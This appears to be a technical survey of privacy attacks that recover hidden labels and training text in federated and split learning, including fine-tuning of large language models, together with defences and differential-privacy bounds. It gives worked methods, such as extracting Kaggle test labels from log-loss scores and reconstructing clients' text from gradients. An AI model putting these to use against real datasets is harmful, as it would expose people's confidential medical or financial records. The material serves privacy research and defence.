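| Task | Assignments tested | Records in the right cluster | Attack accuracy, no top model | Attack accuracy, top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.929 |
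| Credit | 2 | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.940 |
| MNIST, three digits | 6 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, five digits | 26 | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.889 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 190 | 0.887 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

The joint models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on these tasks, so the attacker nearly matched them in most cases. Nearly all of the attacker's accuracy comes from the clustering. The gradient comparison only matches labels to clusters, which takes one yes-or-no answer for the entire dataset with two classes and about 22 with ten.

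The attack therefore depends on whether the attacker's records form clusters that match the labels. Images of digits and measurements of tumours both do. With three of the 30 tumour features, 88.4% of records landed in the right cluster. On the credit data, an attacker with a single feature put 48.7% of records in the right cluster and guessed 50.8% of the labels correctly. The attack would work poorly on advertising records, which don't form natural groups, and on Liu, Xu and colleagues' task of telling odd digits from even ones.

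On the credit data, the attack's 94% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 91% from always guessing the more common label, which by Jiang and colleagues' count is about ten times as common as the other. They also report a gain of 50% to 90% over earlier attacks, but they ran one of those attacks, model completion, without the known labels it needs, which reduced it to guessing.

The other assumption is that the top model's starting weights are positive. If B's single output passes through a top weight of 1.5, the gradient (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1.5), and the cosines stay the same. If the weight is −1.5, the gradient becomes (3, −1.5), and B chooses the wrong assignment for everyone, so an accuracy of 0.93 would become 0.07. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by starting both the real and the simulated top models with only positive weights. Standard methods draw both positive and negative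 starting weights, so a label party that uses one already breaks this assumption.

Even matching signs shouldn't be enough to recover the labels in the MNIST tasks with a top model. The top model's last layer has one set of weights for each digit. Swapping the weights for 3 and 7, along with the labels 3 and 7, leaves all the gradients unchanged and all the positive weights positive. The first-round gradient therefore can't show which assignment is right unless the simulated top model matches the real one in more than its signs, for example by having the same starting weights. The accuracies of 0.83 to 0.98 suggest that it did, so they are weak evidence that the attack works against a label party that keeps its weights secret. Without a top model the problem doesn't arise, because all the parties agree on which logit stands for which class.

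### When the labels are text

Large language models remove this obstacle, because the attacker often starts with a good copy of the hidden part. Companies adapt these models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on the company's own documents. Many can't afford the hardware, so they rent it and split the model. In the three-part arrangement that *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes, the client keeps the first few layers (the head) and the last few (the tail), and a server runs the large middle part. The client holds the text and the labels, and the server is the attacker. In the simpler two-part version, the client sends its labels to the server openly.

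A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If a client trains on the sentence "The biopsy showed cancer", the inputs are "The biopsy showed" and the labels are "biopsy showed cancer". A server that recovers the labels therefore has the whole text except its first word.

The server usually knows the tail's original weights, because the model is public or because the server's owner supplied it. Fine-tuning changes these weights only slightly. Suppose that after "The biopsy showed", the public tail gives probabilities of 0.5 to "cancer", 0.3 to "inflammation" and 0.2 to "nothing", and that the three words have the output weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The gradient for the last layer's input would be (−1.2, 0.4) if the next word is "cancer", (0.8, −1.6) if it is "inflammation" and (1.8, 1.4) if it is "nothing". The client's weights have changed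 slightly, so the gradient the server receives, (−1.1, 0.5), matches none of these exactly, but it is close only to the one for "cancer".

When the tail has several layers, the server runs the same kind of search as ExPLoit but keeps the stand-in top model fixed. As *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the server gives every position in the text an adjustable score for each word in the vocabulary, computes the gradient these scores would produce, and adjusts the scores until that gradient matches the real one. It then reads off the highest-scoring word at each position. The gradient has a separate row for every position in every document, so a larger batch doesn't hide anything. The client averages the loss over all the tokens, but the server can undo this because it has to know which positions contain real text to run its part of the model.

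Miao and colleagues attacked a model at regular intervals over 600 steps of fine-tuning, with five layers in the client's tail. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which is 1 when the text has all the right words in the right order. For one model, the scores were 1.00 on programming instructions, 1.00 on school maths problems and 0.96 on questions about everyday objects, even though the client had deleted part of each gradient as a defence.

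*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks on undefended models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It scores the attacks with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, regardless of order. The ranges cover four models.

| Attack | What the server uses | Banking requests | Requests to a digital assistant | Mental health conversations |
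|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Forward | Activations and the tail | 0.11–0.13 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.65–0.71 |
| TAG | Gradient matching | 0.53–0.98 | 0.80–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| LAMP | Gradient matching and a language model that favours natural text | 0.77–0.98 | 0.81–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| BiSR | Gradient matching and inversion of the head's output | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

Jin and colleagues gave the server the client's exact weights after every training step, which most servers would not have. Miao and colleagues gave the server only the original public weights and got results about as good, so the extra information probably matters little.

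In Direct Forward, the server feeds the middle part's output into its copy of the tail and reads the predicted next words, without guessing labels. Direct Forward does poorly on short requests, which are hard to predict, and much better on long conversations. Its scores on the conversations also rose during fine-tuning, because the client was training the model to predict this text.

A similar attack works after training, when no gradients are left. In *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026), clients used their fine-tuned models to answer questions while the server fed the middle part's output into the original public tail. The server recovered the answers with BLEU scores, which measure shared runs of words, of 0.80 to 0.86 on financial questions, 0.47 to 0.52 on medical ones and 0.65 to 0.81 on general ones. It recovered almost nothing of the questions, with scores of 0.02 or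 less, because the tail predicts what the model will write next and the model doesn't write the questions.

Gu and colleagues also built a stronger attack that recovers the questions from the head's output, and used it to test whether keeping more layers on the client's side would help. When they increased both the head and the tail from three layers to six, the attack's score for the answers fell from 0.95 to 0.83. If the top model is unknown, the attacker has to learn more from scratch with each added layer. Added layers give much less protection to a client that starts from a public model, because the attacker already has a close copy of each one.

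The server sees activations as well as gradients, and the activations alone can reveal a lot of text, so it is easy to overestimate what the gradients add. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) separates the two. Its basic attacker uses the activations to list a few likely tokens for each position, then keeps those whose recomputed activations match. A second attacker replaces half of that list with tokens chosen using the gradient. As controls, the paper repeats the second attack with a gradient from a different document, and with random tokens in place of the ones chosen using the gradient. The gradient adds information only if the second attacker does better than these controls.

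## Labels recovered from loss scores and tree splits

An attacker can also recover labels without receiving a gradient or training a model. A single score can be enough if it measures how well the attacker's chosen predictions fit the hidden labels.

### A perfect score without a classifier

In 2017 Kaggle ran a contest to sort photographs of the cervix into three categories, to help doctors choose treatment for women at risk of cancer. Kaggle kept the labels of the 512 test images secret. Entrants could submit probabilities for each image up to five times a day, and got back their log-loss, which is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the images. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, worked out all 512 labels from these scores. He reached a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848 without downloading the images.

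In most submissions, Whitehill chose probabilities for six images so that each of their 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings gave a different loss. He gave images he hadn't reached yet a probability of 1/3 for every category. Such an image adds ln 3 to the total loss whatever its label, so he could subtract its share, find the loss on the six, and identify their labels. In the next submission he entered those six labels as known and moved on to six more images. The attack took 98 submissions, or about three weeks at the daily limit.

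He stopped at six images because of rounding. A score with five decimals can be off by 0.000005. The score averages over 512 images, so the average loss of the six can be off by 0.000005 × 512/6 ≈ 0.0004. The 729 possible losses were at least 0.0015 apart, so the nearest one was always the right one. Seven images have 2,187 possible labellings, and he never found probabilities that kept their losses even 0.0001 apart.

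Kaggle awarded the prize money on a larger test set, and Whitehill dropped to 225th because he had entered a probability of 1/3 for each class on all the new images. He also simulated a contest that scores only a fixed, secret quarter of the test set, so the attacker has to work out which images count as well as their labels. The attack got 93.6% of the labels right when scores were reported to five decimals, 59.4% with three and 38.8% with one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

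### Primes as odds

Whitehill found his probabilities by random search. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with a formula. The attacker gives each record a different prime number p as its odds of being positive and submits the prediction p/(1 + p). For example, three records with the primes 2, 3 and 5 get the predictions 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6.

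Suppose the true labels are 1, 0 and 1. The model gave the correct answers probabilities of 2/3, 1/4 and 5/6, so the log-loss is

−(1/3) × ln(2/3 × 1/4 × 5/6) = −(1/3) × ln(10/72) = 0.658

The denominator, 72 = 3 × 4 × 6, is the same for any labels. The numerator contains the prime of every positive record and a 1 for every negative one. The attacker undoes the logarithm and the average:

72 × exp(−3 × 0.658) ≈ 10 = 2 × 5

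A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so records 1 and 3 are positive. In general, for N records, the product of the positive records' primes equals T × exp(−N × loss), where T is the product of (1 + p) over all records and p is each record's prime. With unlimited precision, one score would reveal every label in a dataset of any size.

### Precision, rounding and the size of the test set

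Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and the product of the first 14 primes has 17. In simulations with this format, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label for up to 10 records from one score. Above 47 records, accuracy fell to zero.

Their theorem for limited precision overstates how many labels one score can reveal. It caps the largest usable prime, and with 64-bit numbers that cap would allow about 3,000 labels per score. But a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values, so it can't identify more than 64 two-class labels. The theorem allows more because its proof shows only that the submitted predictions remain distinguishable, not that the resulting losses do.

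A practical attacker probes a few records at a time, as Whitehill did, and predicts 1/2 for the rest. With five records per query, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label in four real datasets. One dataset of 569 breast tumours took 114 queries, and another of 25,000 film reviews took 5,000. The calculations took under a tenth of a second, so the attacker is limited by the number of scores available. At five scores a day, recovering the tumour labels would take 23 days and the review labels almost three years.

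With one query per dataset, the attack's accuracy was between 26% and 49%, no better than guessing. On the surgery dataset it was 26.47%, exactly the share of patients who died (81 of 306), so the attack had in effect marked every patient as dead.

Rounding also hides more when the test set is large, because each record has less effect on the average. Five records with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 can give the products 21 and 22, and the two scores differ by ln(22/21)/N, where N is the number of test records. The difference is 0.00008 for 569 records, which is still visible after rounding to five decimals, but only 0.000002 for 25,000 records, which is too small. The attacker would then have to probe fewer records at a time or submit more extreme predictions.

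### Noisy scores and several classes

If the label holder adds noise to its scores, the attacker can space the possible losses further apart. Aggarwal and colleagues replace the primes with odds of 3 raised to the power 2ⁱ × N × τ, where i is the record's position, N is the number of records and τ is the largest possible error. For three records and an error of up to 0.1, the odds are 1.93, 3.74 and 13.97, which give predictions of 0.659, 0.789 and 0.933.

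The eight possible losses then lie 0.22 apart, starting at 1.779 when all three records are negative. A positive first record lowers the loss by one step, a positive second record by two and a positive third record by four. If the labels are 1, 0 and 1, the true loss is 0.681, but suppose the label holder reports 0.75. The attacker computes (1.779 − 0.75)/0.22 ≈ 4.7 and rounds to 5, which can only be 4 + 1, so records 1 and 3 are positive. In the attack by Aggarwal and colleagues, the attacker compares the reported score with the losses for all 2ᴺ labellings, but this division gives the same answer directly.

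The odds needed grow extremely fast with the number of records, and with a single score this growth is provably unavoidable for any choice of predictions. With noise of up to 0.01, one score revealed the labels of 12 records. A thirteenth would need odds of about 10⁵⁰⁸, and the standard number format can't hold values above about 10³⁰⁸. The limit was 8 records with noise of up to 0.1 and 6 with noise of up to 1. Contest sites often refuse predictions closer to 0 or 1 than 10⁻¹⁵, which would lower the limit for noise of up to 0.01 from 12 to 8. Using several queries overcame the noise at all three levels.

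For more than two classes, the attacker uses powers of the primes. With three classes, a record with the prime 2 gets predictions in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and a record with the prime 3 gets 1 : 3 : 9. If the first record belongs to class 3 and the second to class 2, the loss is 1.013. The attacker computes 7 × 13 × exp(−2 × 1.013) ≈ 12 = 2² × 3¹, and the exponents 2 and 1 identify classes 3 and 2. Larger powers need more digits of precision, so each score yields fewer labels as the number of classes grows.

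### Other loss functions

*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack from log-loss to any two-class loss that is the sum of a part that depends only on the predictions and a separate term for each positive record. Squared error has this form because a prediction u adds (1 − u)² to the loss if the record is positive and u² if it is negative, a difference of 1 − 2u.

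An attacker could submit predictions of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 for three records. The squared errors for these records would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 higher, respectively, if their labels were positive rather than negative. If all three were negative, the squared errors would add up to 0.4525. A reported average of 0.3175 means a total of 0.9525, which is 0.5 higher. Only 0.1 + 0.4 gives 0.5, so records 1 and 3 are positive. Noise protects labels better with squared error than with log-loss, because one label can never change the total squared error by more than 1.

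Their experiments on noisy scores included the Itakura-Saito loss, which has no such ceiling. To learn which of 2,201 *Titanic* passengers survived, the attacker needed 220 queries when the noise was at most 0.0001 and 1,100 when it was about as large as the loss itself.

For contests that require a model instead of a list of predictions, the follow-up paper proposes hiding the attack in a network's last layers. One layer has only negative weights and replaces negative results with zero, which erases positive inputs, and the next adds constants that produce the chosen prediction. This fails for negative inputs, because a negative number times a negative weight is positive. The network also gives every record the same prediction, so a loss averaged over many records would reveal only how many belong to each class. To learn which records are positive, the attacker's model would have to distinguish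 individual records and give each its own odds.

### When a collaborator receives such a score

The attack works only if the label holder scores predictions that the attacker chooses. Contests do this, and so might a hospital that lets an outside company test its diagnostic software against confidential diagnoses. The hospital may regard one average loss over hundreds of patients as harmless, but a company that knows which patient each prediction is for can link the recovered diagnoses to names.

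Ordinary vertical training doesn't create this situation. The label party calculates the loss and doesn't need to send it to anyone. Even if a feature party received the loss, for example to follow training progress, it would be submitting embeddings rather than predictions, and the top model would change them in ways the feature party couldn't calculate.

The risk is greatest when there is no top model and the label party has no features. The feature party could then send the logits ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5, which the label party would convert into the probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. This attack would be pointless with unencrypted gradients, because the signs of the gradients already reveal the labels, but a reported loss would reveal the labels even when the gradients are encrypted. The attacker would have to send false logits, which spoils that round of training and isn't honest-but-curious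 behaviour.

### How two parties split a tree

Decision trees leak labels in a different way. Many companies prefer them to neural networks for tables of customer data. A tree sorts records by a series of questions, such as whether a blood value is above 6. Each question splits the records in one node into two smaller nodes, and the final nodes are called leaves. A random forest trains many trees independently and combines their predictions by vote. XGBoost, a popular form of boosting, adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the remaining errors.

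XGBoost chooses its splits using residuals, which the label party has to encrypt because they reveal the labels, according to *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025). *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard protocol. For each possible split on its own features, the feature party adds up the encrypted residuals on each side and returns the totals. The label party decrypts them, chooses the best split and tells the party that owns the feature, which divides the records and sends back a list of those on one side.

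Suppose six patients all start with a predicted probability of 0.5, and the first three have a disease. Their residuals are −0.5, and those of the other three are 0.5. XGBoost scores a question by

½ × [G_L²/H_L + G_R²/H_R − G²/H]

where G is the sum of the residuals in the node, H is the sum of p(1 − p), and L and R mark the two sides. (Two constants that discourage complicated trees are left out here.) A question that separates patients 1, 2 and 3 from the others scores ½ × (2.25/0.75 + 2.25/0.75) = 3. One that separates patients 1, 2 and 4 from the others scores only 0.33. The label party chooses the first, and the feature party, which knows who is on each side, learns that this division fits the labels well.

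Encryption therefore hides the residuals but not the lists of records in the nodes. Cheng and colleagues pointed out this weakness themselves and measured it by leaf purity, the share of a leaf's records that belong to its most common class. Average purity fell from 0.81 in the first tree to 0.67 in the second on one credit dataset, and from 0.72 to 0.64 on another. They regard the second-tree values as safe.

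These purity figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. On the first dataset, the first tree classified 93% of people correctly but identified almost none of those in financial trouble, so about 93% of people must belong to the larger class. Average purity can't be lower than that share, however the tree divides people. The figures may come from a sample with more balanced classes.

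There is better evidence that the early trees leak most. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, Kang, Ren and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 50 trees each and measured the mutual information between leaf membership and the labels, which dropped sharply over the first few trees and then fluctuated. Later trees sort records by the model's remaining error, which reveals less about the label.

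### ID2Graph

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-based Vertical Federated Learning*, turned the lists into an attack. ID2Graph needs the lists, the attacker's own features and the number of classes:

1. Draw a graph with one point per record, and connect two records whenever they share a leaf, as far as the attacker can follow the tree. The weight of a connection is the sum over all trees in which this happens. In a random forest, every tree counts as 1. In XGBoost, the first tree counts as 1, the second as 0.6, the third as 0.36 and so on, because later trees leak less.
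2. Divide the graph into communities, which are groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them.
3. Add each record's community to the attacker's own features as extra columns, and run k-means with one cluster per class.

Suppose the first XGBoost tree puts the six patients into the leaves {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the second puts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Two patients who share a leaf gain a connection of weight 1 from the first tree and 0.6 from the second, so patients 1 and 2 have a connection of 1.6, patients 1 and 3 of 1, and patients 3 and 4 of 0.6. The Louvain community method then looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of the total weight that falls inside the groups minus the share expected if the connections were random. The grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} scores 0.824 − 0.507 = 0.317, while {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} scores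 0.804 − 0.620 = 0.184. The attack picks the first, which matches the diagnoses.

A cruder attack gives the same label to any two records that ever share a node. It would fail here because patient 3 shares a leaf with patient 1 in one tree and with patient 4 in the other, so all six patients would end up in one group.

Takahashi and colleagues tested ID2Graph on models with five trees, each up to six splits deep. The attacker held a random half of the features, or half of each image. The researchers scored the clusters by V-measure, which ranges from 0 for no match with the classes to 1 for a perfect match. For two equally common classes, a clustering that gets 80% of records right scores 0.28, and one that gets 90% right scores 0.53.

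| Dataset | Classes | Attacker's own features only | ID2Graph, random forest | ID2Graph, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Parkinson's disease | 2 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Obesity | 7 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Phishing websites | 2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Avila | 12 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Drive | 11 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
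| Fars | 8 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Pucrio | 5 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The phishing result is the clearest evidence that the lists themselves leak labels, because clustering the attacker's own features revealed nothing about the labels. But the score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the random forest and 0.18 for XGBoost. On Fashion-MNIST, much of the score came from natural groups in the images, and the lists added less than 0.1 to it.

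Deeper trees generally leaked more about the labels because their leaves are purer. Very deep trees sometimes leaked less, since a leaf with a single record doesn't link that record to any others. Adding trees helped the attacker with random forests, but too many trees weakened the attack on XGBoost.

Like the other clustering attacks, ID2Graph needs extra information to match its clusters to labels, such as the label of one patient in each cluster. A similar attack by Kang and colleagues measures how similar two records are by the proportion of trees in which they fall in the same leaf. It then clusters the records by similarity and uses one known label in each cluster to label the rest. The attack recovered up to 84% of the labels in an artificial dataset of 2,000 records, where guessing would get 50%.

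### Limiting what a node reveals

Takahashi and colleagues propose a matching defence, ID-LMID, in which the label party hides any node whose label mix differs too much from that of the whole dataset. For each class c, let π_c be its share of all records, q_c its share inside the node and r_c its share outside. A feature party may see the node only if

max( Σ q_c ln(q_c/π_c), Σ r_c ln(r_c/π_c) ) ≤ ξ

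where ξ is a limit that the label party sets. The two sums are KL divergences, and the larger one is an upper bound on the mutual information between a record's label and whether it is in the node.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a disease, and a node holds 20 patients, 15 of them ill. The sum inside the node is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.2) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.8) = 0.70, and the sum outside is 0.08. With a limit of 0.5, the label party has to hide this node. It rejects any split from a feature party that would create such a node. If one of its own splits would create one, it keeps the lists of patients on each side to itself and builds that part of the tree using only its own features. To check a feature party's splits, the label party needs the label mix on each side, which the feature party can total under encryption.

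In tests against ID2Graph, this balanced accuracy and leakage better in most settings than randomly flipping labels or having the label party build the first tree alone. It can also reduce communication. With a limit of 0.5, the parties exchanged 36% as many encrypted numbers as usual for random forests and 68% as many for XGBoost. The joint model loses more accuracy if the label party has no features with which to build the hidden parts.

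The limit protects common labels less than rare ones. If 80% of all patients are healthy, a node with 30 healthy patients and no ill ones scores ln(1/0.8) = 0.22, so it passes a limit of 0.5 even though it reveals all 30 diagnoses. When two classes are equally common, even a pure node scores only 0.69, so the limits of 1 and 2 that Takahashi and colleagues also tested would hide nothing.

They conclude that an attacker can't extract more information about the labels than ξ, whatever it does with the lists. Their proof covers one node at a time, but ID2Graph combines many. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and in each of five trees one node holds half the patients, 70% of them ill. Each node scores 0.08, which is within even the strictest limit they tested, 0.1. If the trees provided independent evidence, a patient in all five nodes would have a 98.6% probability of being ill. Real trees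 share much of their evidence, so the probability would be lower, but the limit on each node doesn't restrict how much an attacker can learn by combining them.

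## What counts as better than chance

An attacker that guesses 94% of the labels correctly may have learned almost nothing from the collaboration. On the credit data used to test the Label Enumeration Attack, for example, always guessing the more common label would score about 91%. Judging an attack therefore requires a baseline for how well the attacker could have guessed without it, and papers use three different ones.

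### Three ways to guess without attacking

Suppose hospital B has MRI scans of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer. The scans show a shadow in 250 patients, and 150 of these have cancer. Among the 750 patients without a shadow, 50 have cancer.

If B tosses a coin for each patient, it gets about 50% right. Uniform guessing like this has an accuracy of 1/K with K classes. If B gives everyone the most common label, "no cancer", it gets 80% right. If B uses the scans and guesses "cancer" only for patients with a shadow, it correctly labels 150 of those patients and 700 of the others, or 85% in all. This rule is the Bayes classifier. It gives each record the most likely label given its features, and no method that uses only the features can do better on average.

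An attack with 84% accuracy on these patients is 34 points better than flipping a coin and 4 points better than always guessing the most common label, but B would have done better by ignoring everything A sent and predicting from the scans. An attack with 95% accuracy labels 100 more patients correctly than B could from the scans alone, so B must have received information about those particular patients.

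*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defends the Bayes baseline with the example of a smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that his risk is raised. The studies didn't violate his privacy, because they would have reached the same conclusion without him. Bun and colleagues were answering a paper that used US census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's new privacy protection as without it, and the paper suggested that the protection might therefore fall short. Bun and colleagues reply that the predictor relies on patterns in the population, so the prediction for a voter could change if she moved across the country, although her ethnicity would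 not.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) similarly objects to comparing what an attacker knew before a data release with what it knows afterwards, because that comparison treats every new piece of general knowledge as a privacy violation.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure:

advantage = attacker's expected accuracy − accuracy of the Bayes classifier

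In the hospital example, the attack with 95% accuracy has an advantage of 0.10 and the one with 84% has an advantage of −0.01.

Nobody knows the exact Bayes classifier for real data, so one substitute is to run the same attack on examples whose labels played no part in training. By this test, Fu and colleagues' passive model completion attack recovered some individual labels on CIFAR-10 but hardly any on Criteo or the breast tissue images.

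The CIFAR-10 result also shows a weakness in the definition, which compares an attacker that has only 40 known labels with an ideal guesser. A person can often name the object in half a photograph, so the Bayes classifier for those half-images may well be more accurate than the attack's 0.80. The advantage would then be zero or negative, even though joint training clearly gave the attacker labels that it could not have worked out by itself.

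An average can also hide a few people about whom the attacker is nearly certain. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes how Abowd and colleagues re-scored an attack that reconstructed individual census records. They excluded everyone in the largest racial or ethnic group in each block, since that group is easy to guess, and compared the attack on the rest with random guesses drawn from the block's remaining mix. The attack predicted race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or more than 900,000 of the roughly 309 million people in the United States in 2010. Abowd and colleagues also outlined a baseline that used people outside the data, but considered it too computationally demanding.

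### An accurate model gives back its training labels

Label differential privacy, one of the defences that failed to stop the spectral attack, has an exact definition. A procedure M satisfies it with strength ε and slack δ if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ only in one record's label, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The slack δ is usually tiny, and the examples below set it to zero. At ε = 0.1, changing one patient's diagnosis can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. At ε = 1, the same change can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely. The output M(D) can be the finished model or the whole sequence of messages that the parties exchange.

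Flipping labels at random before training, known as randomised response, is the simplest way to meet this condition. With two classes, the method flips each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is about 47.5% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1.

Wu and colleagues tried an obvious attack on models trained with this guarantee. The attacker runs the finished model on the training records and takes its predictions as the labels. They call this the simple prediction attack, and its accuracy is just the model's accuracy on its own training data. These are their results at ε = 0.1, in percent:

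| Training method | MNIST, new images | MNIST, attack on training images | CIFAR-10, new images | CIFAR-10, attack on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-1ST | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| LP-1ST, prior from similar data | 97.0 | 96.2 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| LP-1ST, prior from other data | 86.2 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| PATE-FM | 23.6 | 23.0 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| ALIBI | 21.5 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

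LP-1ST is a version of randomised response. When it uses a prior, it draws the random labels only from those that another model predicts are likely for the image. PATE-FM trains several models on separate sets of labels and combines their votes with added noise. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then estimates the original labels.

The attack correctly guessed 96.2% of the MNIST training labels under a very strict privacy guarantee. But the same model was 97.0% accurate on digits it had never seen, so the attack did no better on the training images than the model did on new ones. Across all five methods, including the runs at ε = 1, the attack's largest lead over the model's accuracy on new images was 2.1 percentage points. Only the methods with a prior learned much at ε = 0.1, and most of their accuracy probably came from the prior, which didn't depend on the protected labels.

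A smaller ε wouldn't stop this attack. Wu and colleagues prove that label differential privacy can't guarantee any limit below 100% on raw attack accuracy, however small ε is. They consider two kinds of attacker.

The first kind of attacker already knows how the features relate to the labels. If the features fully determine the label, it gets every label right without looking at the output of training, so no restriction on that output can lower the attacker's accuracy.

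The second kind knows nothing about that relationship and learns it from the model. Suppose there are 10,000 records. Half have the feature value 1 and the label 1, and the other half have the feature value −1 and the label −1. The label party uses randomised response at ε = 0.1, then trains a model that gives each half its most common noisy label. In each half, about 2,625 of the 5,000 noisy labels are still correct. That is 125 more than half, and random variation is typically about 35, so the majority is almost certainly right. The attacker runs the model and gets every label. The bound in the proof is

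expected accuracy ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−(e^ε/(e^ε + 1) − ½)² × n)

where n is the number of records. It gives at least 99.6% here and approaches 100% as n grows, for any ε above zero.

### The limit on advantage

Label differential privacy does limit the advantage, to at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε)

The proof by Wu and colleagues compares the real training run with an imaginary one in which the label party replaces one patient's diagnosis with a fixed value, such as "healthy", and everyone else's labels stay the same. In the imaginary run, the attacker's guess about that patient can't depend on her real diagnosis, so on average it is right no more often than the Bayes classifier's guess.

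The real run differs from the imaginary one in at most one label. Let P be the probability of some outcome in the real run, such as "the attacker guesses cancer", and let Q be its probability in the imaginary run. The definition requires P ≤ e^ε × Q. It also applies to the opposite outcome, so 1 − Q ≤ e^ε × (1 − P). P − Q is largest when both conditions hold with equality, which gives P = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and Q = 1/(1 + e^ε), and their difference is the limit above. The attacker is therefore right about this patient at most that much more often than the Bayes classifier, and averaging over all patients gives the result.

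This limit is often too generous. With two classes, the Bayes classifier is always at least 50% accurate, so the advantage can never exceed 0.5, but the formula gives 0.76 at ε = 2. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, include the baseline in the formula. If the attacker's guess would be right with probability p without the output, then with the output it is right with probability at most

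e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Equivalently, the odds of being right can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The table gives the largest possible advantage under each formula.

| ε | Wu and colleagues, any baseline | Swanberg and colleagues, baseline 50% | Swanberg and colleagues, baseline 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
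| 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

For evenly balanced labels, randomised response exactly reaches the limit in the third column. At ε = 1, the noisy label is correct 73% of the time, 23 percentage points better than guessing by coin flip.

Swanberg and colleagues also bound the total number of labels an attacker is likely to guess correctly. With 1,000 balanced labels at ε = 1, the probability of getting at least a given number right is no higher than the probability of getting at least that many heads from 1,000 coins that each land heads 73% of the time. The probability of getting 770 or more right is therefore at most about 0.3%.

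Both results assume that one person's label doesn't depend on anyone else's. Swanberg and colleagues consider this essential, because when records are correlated, one person's information can affect the output by more than the guarantee allows. Suppose a dataset holds nine scans of the same patient, all with the same diagnosis, and the label party applies randomised response to each label separately at ε = 1. Each noisy label is correct 73% of the time, but the majority of the nine is correct 93% of the time, because the guarantee at ε = 1 covers each record separately and not all nine together. The same problem arises with infectious diseases, where the labels of people in the same household are correlated.

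The best conversion from ε to risk also depends on the type of noise. A single ε describes the worst case, while the full trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives gives more detail. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2025) uses that trade-off to analyse the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. Under a standard conversion, an attacker's advantage could exceed 99 percentage points, and under an earlier refinement it could reach 73. The paper's own calculation limits it to 52 points in the worst case, and to far less for an attacker looking for a rare disease.

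### Testing the limit

Wu and colleagues checked their limit on artificial data, where they could calculate the Bayes classifier exactly. They drew 100 records with 100 features each from two or 100 classes, applied randomised response, trained a simple classifier and ran the simple prediction attack. They repeated this for 1,000 draws of the labels. The attack's advantage stayed below the limit in every setting. With 100 classes it came close to the limit at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, but with two classes the limit was often far above the advantage.

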